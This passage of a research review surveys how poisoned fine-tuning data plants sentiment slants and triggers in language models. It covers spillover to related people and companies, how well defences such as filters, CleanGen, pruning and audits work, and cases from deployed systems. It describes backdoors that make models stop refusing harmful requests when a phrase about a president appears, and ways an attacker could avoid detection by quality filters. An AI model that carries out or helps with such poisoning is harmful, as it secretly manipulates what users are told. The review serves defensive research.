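Students could learn to praise Stalin, but the result depended on the teacher model. GPT-4.1 mini named him in 65% of its answers after training on data from Gemma 3, compared with 0% after training on data from GPT-4.1. Draganov and colleagues tentatively suggest that GPT-4.1 refused to play an admirer of Stalin. It may instead have played the role but left fewer traces of it in short answers about other subjects. Either way, this would be a small obstacle for an attacker, who could use another teacher model.

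Even with Gemma 3 as the teacher, the results for Stalin varied widely. The other three students named him in 2 to 18% of answers. GPT-4.1 did so in 16% after training on the full dataset and in 33% after the researchers removed a random tenth of the examples. Removing those examples should have changed little, so when each result comes from a single training run, a gap of that size between two targets could be due to chance.

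## Spillover to related people, companies and subjects

Hostility planted toward Joe Biden might stay with him or extend to his vice president, his party or politicians in general.

Yan and colleagues ran the most detailed test of spillover. For each of their three targets, they chose nine comparison subjects and had ChatGPT write roughly 200 requests about each, of the same kinds as the requests about the target. They measured how often the clean and poisoned versions of Alpaca were negative about each comparison subject. To rank the subjects by closeness to the target, they compared embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.

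The table shows the change in negative answers, in percentage points, with the most similar subjects first.

| Similarity rank | Joe Biden steered | OpenAI steered | Abortion steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | +44.5 | +66.0 | +22.0 |
| 1 | Kamala Harris, +1.5 | DeepMind, +5.3 | Euthanasia, +2.9 |
| 2 | Donald Trump, +0.5 | SpaceX, +1.5 | Gun control, −0.5 |
| 3 | Jeff Bezos, −0.9 | Google, +1.0 | Censorship, +2.4 |
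| 4 | Tim Cook, +1.0 | Bloomberg, +0.9 | Capital punishment, −2.5 |
| 5 | Elon Musk, −0.5 | Pfizer, +2.5 | Vaccinations, +0.5 |
| 6 | Leonardo DiCaprio, 0.0 | Anthropic, +1.0 | Affirmative action, −0.5 |
| 7 | Jackie Chan, +1.4 | Toyota, 0.0 | LGBTQ+ rights, −0.5 |
| 8 | Isaac Newton, 0.0 | Amazon, 0.0 | Immigration policies, +1.4 |
| 9 | Geoffrey Hinton, −0.5 | Walmart, +0.5 | Freedom of speech, 0.0 |

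Yan and colleagues conclude that the attack barely affects related subjects, although it tends to affect more similar ones slightly more. The most similar subject had the largest rise in all three groups, which would happen only about once in 729 times if similarity made no difference. Among the other subjects, the pattern is weak. The attack shifted sentiment toward Pfizer more than toward SpaceX or Google, and toward Jackie Chan almost as much as toward Kamala Harris.

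Their attack on Python programs was similarly narrow. The poisoned model added the planted line to 39.6% of its Python answers but only 3.0% of its answers to Java questions.

### How small a change the test could detect

Each percentage comes from only about 200 answers, so some of these changes could be chance. If the clean model is negative in a share p₁ of n answers and the poisoned model in a share p₂, the standard error of the difference is

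√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ).

For DeepMind, negative answers rose from 6.2% to 11.5%, or from about 12 of 200 answers to 23. The rise of 5.3 percentage points has a standard error of 2.8 points, so it is about 1.9 standard errors from zero, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. It is also the largest of 27 changes. Even if poisoning had no effect, one or two of 27 comparisons would be expected to show a change at least that many standard errors from zero.

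The formula treats the two sets of answers as independent, but both models answered the same requests, which probably makes the true error smaller. However, the formula also leaves out differences between training runs, and a second model trained on the same data might give a different result for DeepMind.

The test measures spillover less precisely when the clean model was already often negative. Clean Alpaca never criticized Harris, and the poisoned model did so in about 3 of 200 answers. The poisoned model's true rate for her is therefore very unlikely to exceed 5%, far below the 44.5% for Biden. Clean Alpaca was negative about Trump in 35.5% of its answers, so the standard error of the change for him is 4.8 points. The measured change of 0.5 points is compatible with a fall of up to about 9 points or a rise of up to about 10.

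The test can thus rule out hostility spreading to Harris at nearly full strength, but it can't distinguish a rise of a few points from no rise. With 800 requests per subject, the same percentages for DeepMind would be about 3.7 standard errors apart.

Averaging across the subjects in each group gives slightly more precise estimates. Sentiment toward the nine companies used as comparisons for OpenAI became more negative by an average of 1.4 points, about two standard errors, and did not become less negative for any of them. The model may therefore have become slightly more hostile toward companies in general. The average changes for the Biden and abortion groups were 0.3 and 0.4 points, well within the range expected by chance.

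Even a real rise may not come from the planted opinion. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) found that much of the change in untargeted traits did not depend on which trait the training targeted, though it studied traits of a model's behaviour rather than opinions about named subjects. Yan and colleagues trained a model on the same requests with unslanted answers. It would have been a good comparison here, but they report the contrast results only against the clean model.

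Their test also covered only hostile steering and counted only negative answers, so the figures would not show if the poisoned model had become neutral about Harris where the clean one praised her. The comparison subjects left out some of the most closely related ones, such as Sam Altman and ChatGPT for OpenAI, or the Democratic Party for Biden.

### Later tests with distant comparisons

Newer experiments have also found little spillover, but they mostly tested subjects that have little in common with the target. *VISTA* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) fine-tuned three vision-language models to be hostile to one of five companies: Uber, Starbucks, Boeing, TikTok or Volkswagen. Half of the fine-tuning examples were hostile, and the rest were balanced answers on unrelated topics.

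After training, the models were negative in an average of 56 to 85% of answers about the target company. They were negative in 6 to 7% of answers about the other four companies, within two points of the rate before training. These figures are averages across companies, so the change could be larger for one pair. Liao and colleagues also did not test spillover between close competitors, such as from Boeing to Airbus.

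In *Propaganda AI*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) made four language models hostile to a well-known public figure, whom they do not name. The models were negative in 73 to 88% of answers about that person and positive in 62 to 71% of answers to control questions. The controls covered a wide range of unrelated topics, so they did not test whether the hostility spread to similar celebrities.

In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) use "spillover" to mean the spread of a planted behavior to other tasks, rather than to other subjects. They trained models to insert a chosen name, place, animal or year when doing a particular task, such as writing a poem. On average, the insertion appeared in only 0.47% of outputs for other tasks. This shows that a planted habit can stay almost entirely within one kind of task, but it doesn't show whether a planted opinion about one person would spread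 to others.

### Slants that spread across political topics

An earlier experiment found much wider spillover. In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024), Chen, He and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 on about 1,000 answers that leaned left or right on one political topic, then tested the models on that topic and five others. To keep the topics separate, they removed training requests that touched on any of the other five.

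GPT-4 labelled each new answer as left-leaning (−1), neutral (0) or right-leaning (+1), and the researchers averaged the labels. Some averages shifted by nearly 2, the maximum possible. After training on right-leaning answers about race, GPT-3.5 also leaned strongly right on science. Chen and colleagues report that 100 examples were enough to shift a model's leaning across topics, and that the effect persisted when slanted examples made up only 2% of the training data.

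The difference from Yan and colleagues' results probably comes from what the poisoned answers had in common. Conservative answers about immigration fit a conservative outlook that also implies views on guns and science, so a model can reproduce them by adopting the whole outlook. Criticism of OpenAI, by contrast, does not imply any particular view of Toyota.

Biden falls between these cases. Alpaca's answers about Harris and Trump changed little, even though a partisan critic of Biden would probably attack Harris and defend Trump. One reason may be that its poisoned answers contained mild criticism that a commentator of any party could make. Bowen and colleagues used hostile answers in the voice of a Fox News personality, which might have more effect on what a model says about other politicians.

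### A trigger that reached other presidents

The trigger can also spill over, so that a planted behaviour starts when the user mentions someone other than the intended person. *ToxScreen* reports a case of this in an attack separate from its sentiment attack on Elon Musk.

The researchers trained models to stop refusing harmful requests when a prompt contained a phrase referring to Joe Biden, such as "POTUS Joe" or "Commander-in-Chief Biden". In Llama 3.1 8B, phrases referring to Donald Trump and Barack Obama had the same effect, at rates of up to 97%, although neither man was part of the planted trigger. The researchers conclude that the model had learned a trigger covering prominent US political figures.

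In this experiment, the trigger spread across names. The model complied with harmful requests when Trump's name appeared, but nobody measured whether it also spoke differently about him. A model could respond to all three names as triggers and still express a different sentiment toward each man.

The 97% should be compared with a baseline from the refusal experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, where strings that were not the trigger had a median success rate of 53%. This model often stopped refusing without any political phrase, which probably explains part of the 97%. The spread to Trump and Obama may still be real, since phrases for them also suppressed an internal signal of refusal.

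The Reagan trigger in Phantom Transfer spread in a milder way, since mentioning the United States also partly set it off.

### Related favourites in Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues provide the clearest recent evidence that a preference itself can spread. The table compares how often models named the target as their favourite with how often they named either the target or a related name. The models were trained on Gemma 3's answers, with a random tenth of the examples removed.

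| Target | Related names also accepted | GPT-4.1, target | GPT-4.1, target or related | GPT-4.1 mini, target | GPT-4.1 mini, target or related |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | Christianity, Orthodoxy | 64% | 88% | 66% | 82% |
| Stalin | Lenin, Putin, Khrushchev | 33% | 55% | 59% | 63% |
| Reagan | Bush, Coolidge | 80% | 90% | 78% | 64% |
| United Kingdom | Ireland | 50% | 60% | 36% | 52% |

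Clean models scored near zero even on the wider count. Draganov and colleagues interpret the higher figures for Catholicism and Stalin as a sign of a general shift in sentiment, not only a preference for the target.

The Reagan figures for GPT-4.1 mini show how noisy the comparison is. The wider count includes every answer that names Reagan, so it can't be lower than the narrower count if both use the same answers. It is 14 points lower, which suggests that the two counts come from separately generated answers. Each count uses only 50 questions. In GPT-4.1, the gaps of 24 points for Catholicism and 22 for Stalin are harder to explain by chance than the 10-point gaps for Reagan and the United Kingdom.

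Some names are also better evidence of spillover than others. Catholicism is a branch of Christianity, so a model trained to favour Catholicism may just be naming it less precisely when it answers "Christianity". Lenin, Putin and Khrushchev are better evidence because they are different people from Stalin. The count would still miss spillover in a model that always answered "Stalin" but had also become much more favourable to Lenin.

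### What could decide the breadth

Spillover probably depends partly on whether the training data include contrast examples, which are neutral answers about subjects close to the target. Suppose the data contain 100 hostile answers about Biden and nothing about Harris. A model that is hostile to both fits the data as well as one that is hostile only to Biden, so the loss does not penalize hostility toward Harris.

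Now add 20 neutral answers about Harris. If the model still treats the two as one category, it does best by giving hostile answers with probability 100/120. Its total loss on the choice between hostile and neutral is then

−100 log(100/120) − 20 log(20/120) ≈ 54.

A model that separates the two can bring this loss close to zero, so training now teaches the model to separate them. Yan and colleagues point out that an attacker could therefore keep the bias from spreading to a related subject by adding unbiased examples about it. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that a loyalty planted toward one politician also spread to similar politicians when the training data lacked contrast examples.

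Contrast examples can't fully explain why spillover was limited, because Yan and colleagues added none for Harris or DeepMind, yet the slant hardly spread to them. The ordinary answers in Alpaca's data may also have helped contain it. In *ToxScreen*'s attack with Biden phrases, the clean versions of the poisoned requests contained no trigger, so they taught the model to refuse when no phrase was present but didn't teach it to refuse when the phrase referred to another president.

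Spillover probably also depends on how specific the poisoned prompts are. Yan and colleagues' requests were about Biden himself, including his policies and record. *ToxScreen* attached phrases for Biden to unrelated requests, and some of those phrases used titles that Trump and Obama have also held. A rule about presidents would fit such data almost as well as a rule about Biden. Phantom Transfer's data do not mention the target, so nothing in them distinguishes Catholicism from the rest of Christianity.

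The result also depends on how the model represents the category. In a simple picture, the slant of an answer is a weighted sum of the numbers that represent its subject. Let h_B be the list of numbers for Biden and h_H the list for Harris. Training that changes the slant for Biden by some amount then changes it for Harris by that amount multiplied by

(h_B · h_H) / (h_B · h_B).

The embeddings of Biden and Harris had a similarity of 0.90. If the slant had carried over from Biden to Harris in that proportion, and the share of negative answers had followed the slant directly, negative answers about Harris would have risen by about 40 percentage points instead of 1.5.

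At least part of this explanation must therefore be wrong for Alpaca. The embeddings came from a separate OpenAI model, which gave even Isaac Newton a similarity of 0.77 to Biden, so they may be a poor guide to how Alpaca represents people. The clean training data may also have cancelled the part of the change that Biden and Harris shared. Or the answers about Harris may have become slightly less positive without becoming negative, which the measure would have missed.

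No published experiment on sentiment appears to have separated these influences. Separating them would require planting the same slant with and without neutral answers about close neighbours in the training data, then measuring the full range of sentiment toward each neighbour.

### Relations that remain untested

No published study appears to have measured whether hostility planted toward a company spreads to its founder, or the reverse. *ToxScreen*'s attack on Musk comes closest. In one example, a user asks about Tesla's factories and manufacturing strategy without naming Musk, and the model's response criticizes the owner's "erratic management style".

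The experiment can't show how much hostility to Musk spread to Tesla, because the researchers' definition of the target already linked him to his companies. Their list of names for Musk included "the Tesla CEO" and "the SpaceX founder", and the judge model's instructions counted criticism of his companies as criticism of him. A proper test would score the person and the company separately.

A test of spillover would also need to measure it in both directions. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* found that, under SFT, the effect of training one trait on a second poorly predicted the effect of training the second on the first. Similarly, poisoning answers about Tesla might change the model's sentiment toward Musk more than poisoning answers about Musk changes its sentiment toward Tesla.

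Evidence on different names for the same person is also indirect. *ToxScreen*'s Biden trigger worked for the exact name "Joe Biden", which never appeared in the training data, but the phrases that did appear shared words with it. The planted behaviour was again a loss of refusals. It is unknown whether a slant learned from a person's legal name would carry over to a nickname or stage name that shares no words with it.

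The closest result on spillover into other languages is about facts rather than sentiment. *Layer of Truth* (2025) found that beliefs planted through further pre-training carried over to other languages, but the models expressed them more weakly and ambiguously there. Sentiment planted in English post-training data might carry over in the same way, in which case a model could give hostile answers about a company in English and more neutral ones in Spanish.

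Hostility toward one company could make a model more favourable to its competitor. Yan and colleagues' figures for DeepMind and Trump count only negative answers, so they don't measure whether praise increased. The preference-data attacks described earlier, through reward models and DPO, also lack comparable measurements for people, companies or subjects closely related to the target.

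## Tests of defences

Developers can look for poisoned examples in the training data or for their effects in the finished model. Checking the data is cheaper because it can stop an attack before the developer pays for training, but some poisoned examples look just like clean ones.

### Filtering by quality

In virtual prompt injection, the poisoned answers follow a hidden instruction that the training examples leave out, so they often fit the visible request poorly. To exploit this weakness, Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT rate the quality of every example and filtered out those below a cut-off. They took the rating method and the cut-off from AlpaGasus, an earlier project to train a better Alpaca on less data.

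The filter was strict. It reduced the training set from 52,002 examples to about 9,200, discarding about 82% of the clean examples along with most of the poison. If p is the original poison rate, and shares s and c of the poisoned and clean examples survive, the new poison rate is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)c).

The rate falls only if s is smaller than c, which was about 18% here. For each attack, the table shows the result and how much the quality of the teacher model's answers to test questions dropped when it slanted them, as rated by GPT-4 on a ten-point scale. The numbers of surviving examples were calculated from the published rates and dataset sizes.

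| Poisoned data | Drop in the teacher's quality score | Poison rate after filtering (1% before) | Poisoned examples left, of 520 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable to Joe Biden | 0.6 | 1.14% | About 106 |
| Favourable to abortion | 0.6 | 0.90% | About 83 |
| Hostile to abortion | 0.8 | 0.70% | About 64 |
| Favourable to OpenAI | 1.1 | 0.13% | About 12 |
| Hostile to Joe Biden | 2.1 | 0.15% | About 14 |
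| Hostile to OpenAI | 2.4 | 0.03% | About 3 |

Poisoned examples survived more often when their slant lowered quality less. Favourable examples about Biden survived slightly more often than clean examples, so their share of the data rose.

Subtle praise passes a quality check because it looks like an ordinary good answer. The teacher model was already positive in 86.5% of its answers about Biden, so an instruction to be more positive often changed little. Unrequested criticism is easier to mark down. The filter also rates examples one at a time, so it can't detect that hundreds of acceptable answers share the same bias.

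When Yan and colleagues trained models on the filtered data, the attacks meant to make them hostile to Biden, hostile to OpenAI or favourable to OpenAI produced results comparable to a clean model's. The other three attacks became weaker but still had some effect.

After filtering, favourable steering toward Biden weakened even though its poison rate had risen, probably because the number of poisoned examples had fallen from 520 to about 106. Hostile steering toward Biden also largely failed with only about 14 poisoned examples left, although its poison rate was still above the 0.1% that had been enough in the full dataset. The surviving examples may also have been the mildest, and training on a smaller dataset for the same number of passes changes a model less.

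### Filters that know about the attack

Draganov and colleagues tested filters under conditions that favoured the defender. They first checked that the filters could catch a conventional attack that used a conspicuous code word. A filter that looked for unusual word frequencies and a judge model that read the examples each removed all of this attack's poisoned data.

Neither filter removed more than 6% of any of the four main Phantom Transfer datasets, even when the researchers gave the judge model a full description of the attack and its target. Less informed versions of the two filters removed 3.6% and 7.8% of a clean dataset, so removing a few per cent doesn't show that a filter has found the poison.

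The poisoning still worked after the data was filtered. GPT-4.1 named Catholicism as its favourite in 66% of answers after filtering by the informed judge, compared with 64% after random removal of a tenth of the data. Having another model reword every training answer helped more, but not in every case. In GPT-4.1 mini, it cut the share of answers naming Reagan from 78% to 24%, but the share naming the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%.

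The researchers also trained a classifier on labelled examples of the poison, which a real defender would not have. The classifier stopped the Stalin attack on GPT-4.1 mini, but the model still named the other three targets in 34 to 56% of answers.

Every example in these datasets was poisoned, so deleting only the worst ones would be a poor strategy even with a better filter. A developer would do better to consider whether to trust the supplier. Draganov and colleagues recommend tracking where data came from, checking datasets as a whole and auditing models after training. They did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice anything wrong with the data.

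Data checks do better when the poison is overt. Lamerton and Roger trained models to encourage extreme harmful actions that favoured a particular politician. Dataset monitoring identified poisoned examples even when they made up a small fraction of the data, although its precision fell as the poisoned share dropped from 12.5% to about 3%.

### Separate data for the reward model

In RLHF, a developer could get the reward model's training data and the SFT data from different sources, so that one poisoned source cannot corrupt both. In the closest test of this defence, Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model to choose among their poisoned models' answers. It rarely chose an answer with a planted mention until most of the answers contained one.

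This probably understates the protection. The answers full of planted mentions came from models that had trained for several rounds on a poisoned reward model's choices. Retraining the language models on the clean reward model's choices might have kept mentions from becoming so common, but the researchers did not do this.

The protection would probably also depend on the dataset. The table shows how often a clean reward model preferred the planted answer to the best original one.

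| Dataset | Favourable to the target | Hostile to the target |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 30.5% | 13.9% |
| SHP | 62.1% | 67.4% |

All four figures are below the 82.8% that nearly every successful attack in *Best-of-Venom* required. But on SHP, even a reward model trained on clean data would often rate the planted answer higher, so it might still amplify some of what the language model learned from poisoned SFT data.

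Separating the data would not undo poisoning at the SFT stage, and virtual prompt injection needs only that stage. The defence also fails if the attacker has poisoned both sources.

Baumgärtner and colleagues consider searching for the poisoned pairs ineffective, because the planted answers closely resemble the originals. Counting how often each name appears might work better than comparing individual texts, since 2,000 of the preferred answers in their SHP data named the same target.

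### Asking the model to avoid bias

If the model is already poisoned, the easiest defence is to add an instruction to each prompt. Yan and colleagues told their models to answer accurately and avoid any potential bias, but this had almost no effect on the sentiment of the poisoned Alpaca models.

The defence worked better on GPT-3.5 Turbo than on Alpaca 7B, cutting negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12%. A clean model gave negative answers 0.5% of the time, so the defence removed about 60% of the increase caused by poisoning. It may have worked better because GPT-3.5 Turbo follows instructions better. Alpaca 7B had also responded weakly when the researchers openly asked it to be negative.

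### CROW and CleanGen

Das and colleagues tested two defences that require neither the training data nor the target's name. One of them, CROW, fine-tunes the suspect model so that its internal activations change more consistently from one layer to the next. CROW's developers observed that these changes are consistent on clean prompts but fluctuate on prompts that contain a trigger.

CleanGen acts during text generation and does not change the model's weights. It compares the probability the suspect model gives each token with the probability a trusted reference model gives it. When the suspect model's probability is disproportionately high, CleanGen replaces the token with one from the reference model.

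The table shows mean negativity scores for models that Das and colleagues made hostile through virtual prompt injection, using answers written by GPT-4. The clean model scored 0.13.

| Target and poison rate (share of fine-tuning examples) | No defence | CROW | CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, 5% | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Joe Biden, 5% | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| OpenAI, 5% | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
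| Abortion, 100% | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Joe Biden, 100% | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| OpenAI, 100% | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.15 |

CROW reduced hostility a little at the lower poison rate and increased it at the higher one. It also lowered the models' accuracy on MMLU, the general knowledge test, from 0.46 to between 0.35 and 0.42.

CROW reduced the hostility of models trained on Llama 2's own slanted answers. When all the SFT examples were poisoned, scores fell from 0.44 to 0.13 for Biden and from 0.58 to 0.10 for OpenAI. CROW had this effect even though a slant about a subject may not produce the irregularity it is designed to remove, because the prompt contains no out-of-place word.

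Those two models lost more accuracy. Their MMLU scores fell from 0.42 to 0.30, not far above the 0.25 expected from guessing, so part of CROW's apparent success may come from general damage to the models. Das and colleagues list the same score for the clean model in every table and apparently did not run CROW on it, so their results don't show how much accuracy an unpoisoned model would lose.

CROW could also make a favourable model too negative. One model trained with DPO to speak well of abortion went from a negativity score of 0.15 to 0.36, higher than any DPO model trained to be hostile to abortion. Its MMLU accuracy was only 0.26 after CROW, so its answers may have been negative because the model was damaged.

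CleanGen was far more successful, bringing scores to between 0.11 and 0.17 across all the hostile attacks with subjects as triggers, including those through SFT and DPO. MMLU accuracy stayed at 0.46 for the models in the table. For models poisoned through the study's other SFT and DPO attacks, individual MMLU results ranged from 0.44 to 0.48, which doesn't match the published averages of about 0.24.

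CleanGen requires more computing resources because the defender has to keep two language models in memory. The test conditions were also close to ideal for CleanGen, since the reference was the clean Llama 2 model from which the poisoned models were made. A defender who has that clean model could use it instead of the suspect one. CleanGen is worthwhile only if the suspect model has learned something useful that the original lacks, but CleanGen may then also replace words that reflect this useful training. A reference from another model family would differ from the suspect model in many harmless ways, which could make poisoned words harder to identify.

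### Searching for the trigger

A defender could also try to identify the trigger for the planted behaviour. One method tested in *ToxScreen* inserted each of about 24,000 tokens into roughly 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the planted behaviour appeared. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. Three methods that used the model's gradients to construct a trigger never recovered the real one. Instead, they produced unrelated strings that got past the model's safeguards.

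The researchers included the real trigger among the candidates and inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared during training. The ranking therefore measures how well a defender could recognize a trigger after trying it, but not how likely they would be to think of it.

Searching for suspicious tokens suits code words because a code word can set off the behaviour in almost any prompt. Adding "Musk" to a question about wind power may not lead the model to discuss him, and the model's hostility toward him can appear in answers to questions that never name him. The search would therefore miss the attack unless the defender already suspected that he was the target.

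Poisoning is much easier to detect when the defender suspects a target and uses a judge model to score sentiment toward it. With a judge like the one in *ToxScreen*, the defender can ask the suspect model a few dozen ordinary questions about Musk and measure the hostility in its answers, without finding a trigger.

The defender still needs a baseline, since clean models criticize some people more than others. Testing a long list of possible targets also produces false alarms. If the test wrongly flags 1% of names, it would flag about ten in a list of 1,000 politicians and companies, even in a clean model.

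*Localize-and-Detect* narrows the list by comparing the fine-tuned model with its base model, the version before fine-tuning. For each candidate task, both models read the same text and predict each next token. If their predictions at one position are the probability distributions p and q, and m is the average of the two, the method calculates

½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m).

This quantity, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the predictions agree and grows as they differ more. The method averages it over many positions and prompts, then keeps the three tasks with the largest averages. In the main experiments, the list contained 141 tasks.

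Ordinary fine-tuning also changes predictions, so a large difference does not prove poisoning. A second stage therefore looks for text of up to six words that appears repeatedly in the fine-tuned model's answers and never in the base model's. It reports a detection if such text appears in at least 60% of the answers to a task.

The first stage also identified the subjects targeted by virtual prompt injection. The second stage is poorly suited to sentiment steering, because a model can criticize Biden in many ways without repeating a phrase. An auditor would probably need to replace that stage with a judge model that compared the sentiment of the two models' answers.

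Another approach does not use the list. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model in a restricted way on a small, fixed dataset can bring out hidden behaviours without the context that normally triggers them. The researchers found this in controlled settings and say the method still needs to be compared with other ways of auditing models.

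### Benchmark scores and pruning

Poisoning can change a model's scores on tests unrelated to the target. *ToxScreen* compared poisoned models with matching clean ones on four standard benchmarks. Average accuracy differed by at most about 2.5%, but scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, shifted by up to 10%. Attacks on sentiment, including the one on Musk, raised TruthfulQA scores, while attacks that stopped models from refusing harmful requests lowered them.

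The researchers suggest using such shifts as a warning sign, but a developer might take a higher truthfulness score for an improvement. Detecting a shift also requires a matching clean model, which the study otherwise assumes the defender does not have. Without one, the defender would not know what score to expect, and harmless fine-tuning could also change the score.

Pruning is meant to remove the planted behaviour by deleting parts of the model. It works best if the behaviour depends on a small part of the network that the model can do without. *ToxScreen* reports some support for this in attacks on refusals. Removing half of the attention heads cut the attack success rate from about 21% to 10%, and removing half of the MLP layers cut it to 7%.

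Sentiment steering was harder to prune away. Removing half of the components lowered its success rate from 46% to about 26%, but MMLU accuracy also fell from 0.58 to about 0.44. This was a 43% reduction in the attack's success rate and a reduction of about 42% in accuracy above the 0.25 expected from guessing. Pruning 90% of the components lowered accuracy to the level of guessing and raised the attack's success rate to between 61% and 81%.

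These pruning results are for attacks that made a model negative in general when a trigger appeared. The researchers did not report a separate result for hostility toward Musk. The rise after heavy pruning may partly reflect errors by the judge model, which had to rate output from badly damaged models.

### Questioning the model

The simplest audit is to ask the model about its preferences. Draganov and colleagues asked models trained to favour Reagan questions such as "What's your favourite thing?", and GPT-5 judged whether something seemed off in the replies. It flagged 100% of the evaluations of models poisoned with the standard attack, but also 30% of those of a clean Gemma 3.

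A false alarm rate of 30% is a serious problem when poisoned models are rare. Suppose a defender evaluates each model once and these rates hold for all of them. If a share b of the models is poisoned, the probability that a flagged model really is poisoned is

b / (b + 0.3(1 − b)).

If ten of 1,000 models were poisoned, the audit would flag all ten and about 297 clean ones, so only 3.3% of the flagged models would be poisoned. If 100 were poisoned, that share would be 27%. The audit would be more useful for clearing models, because in the first case it would leave the other 693 or so clean ones unflagged. If its true detection rate were slightly below 100%, however, it would also clear some poisoned models.

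Repeating the audit could reduce false positives. The 30% is the share of evaluations that flagged one clean model, not the share of clean models that an auditor would wrongly flag. If evaluations were independent, a clean model with that rate would have about a six-in-a-million chance of being flagged ten times in a row. But a clean model with a strong favourite of its own might give the same suspicious answer every time, so an auditor would first need to test many clean models.

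The question about favourites misses slants in longer answers, as does the researchers' own measure of success. A model with an implicit trigger could also pass, since such a general question does not mention the target. Questioning worked much less well against the version of Phantom Transfer that used Reagan as the trigger.

More elaborate audits did no better. Petri, a tool that uses one language model to question another, barely distinguished the poisoned models from the clean one. Starting the model's reply with words such as "My loyalty is to" and letting it continue gave mixed results.

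Lamerton and Roger ran similar audits on their models, giving the auditor different amounts of information. The auditor could hardly tell the trained models from ordinary ones without knowing which politician the model favoured. Detection improved once the auditor knew the name but remained low overall.

### What the defender must know in advance

The table lists what each method requires before the defender begins.

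| Method | What the defender needs | Must the defender suspect the target? |
|---|---|---|
| Quality filter | The training data, and a slant that lowers quality | No |
| Extra clean examples about the target | Control over training | Yes |
| Separate reward-model data | A second source that the attacker has not poisoned | No |
| Debiasing prompt | A model that follows such instructions well | No |
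| CROW | The model's weights | No |
| CleanGen | A trusted reference model and token probabilities from both models | No |
| Token search | The planted behaviour to look for, and a trigger that works as a short string | Yes, if the trigger is a subject |
| Judge model aimed at a target | Questions about the target and a clean model's results on them | Yes |
| *Localize-and-Detect* | The base model and token probabilities from both models | Only as one entry on a list |
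| TruthfulQA | The score of a matching clean model | No |
| Pruning | The model's weights, and a planted behaviour confined to a small part of the model | No |
| Direct questioning | The usual rate of false alarms in clean models | No, but knowing the target helps |

The people with the most relevant knowledge may be unable to combine it. A company worried about hostile answers can question a public chatbot about itself, but it usually has no clean version of the model for comparison. The developer may have the base model and the training data but no reason to suspect that the company is a target.

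## Evidence from deployed systems and from people who use them

A search of news reports up to 4 December 2026 found no case of anyone tracing a deployed model's slant toward a person, company or topic to poisoned post-training data. The search did not cover incident databases or AI companies' threat reports, so it could have missed a case recorded there.

Recent warnings about poisoning rely on other evidence. *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) cites the laboratory finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes an attack on a released model that had an aim other than steering sentiment. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text into public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and the text later let users get past the model's safeguards.

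AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports on a Reddit community with 46,000 followers that discusses how to feed false text to AI systems. Such groups once got a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into DuckDuckGo's AI search summary. A search summary can draw on web pages found when the user asks, so this incident doesn't show that the false text changed any model's weights.

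The absence of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Banerjee and Aarne consider ideological bias the least worrying kind of tampering because standard evaluations can find it relatively easily. But their example is a model that favours the Chinese Communist Party, which many developers would think to test for, while few would think to check for hostility toward a medium-sized company. A developer who did find a slant would still have to work out where it came from.

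### Why a slant does not reveal its cause

Yan and colleagues' Alpaca model, trained without poisoned data, criticized Trump far more often than Biden. Someone who saw only those answers might wrongly suspect a planted bias.

Bayes' rule shows what the answers can and can't establish. For poisoning and any one rival explanation,

P(poisoning | slant) / P(rival | slant) = [ P(slant | poisoning) / P(slant | rival) ] × [ P(poisoning) / P(rival) ].

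If both causes would produce the same answers, the first fraction on the right is 1, so seeing the slant does not change the odds.

A deployed model can be slanted toward or against a person, company or topic for reasons other than poisoned post-training data. It can absorb an attitude from its pre-training text. Its developer can introduce one, deliberately or not, by rewarding certain answers. A system prompt, or the web pages a chatbot retrieves before it answers, can also impose a slant without any training.

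Retrieved web pages can strongly influence chatbots' answers. *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* (Duncan and Schaul, 2026) reports tests of chatbots on questions about the US midterm elections. ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief, a small, newly launched website, in 22% of its answers, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. The site's founder relies on AI agents to compile its information about candidates. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes two news researchers who found leading chatbots citing partisan websites and passing on their talking points as neutral summaries. A voter who noticed a slant in such an answer would have no reason to attribute it to the training data.

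Elon Musk's company xAI identified the cause of one well-known slant in its chatbot, Grok. In May 2025, Grok spent several hours bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, even when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that the change had bypassed the company's review process. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI gave a similar explanation for an incident that February.

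The replies alone could not have shown whether the behaviour came from the prompt or the weights. The models in *Best-of-Venom*, which were trained on poisoned data, also mentioned their targets in answers to unrelated questions. The sudden start was a better clue, because a company can change a prompt at any time, while a slant in the weights arrives with a new version of the model. But companies also update models without announcing it, so an outsider can't rely on timing.

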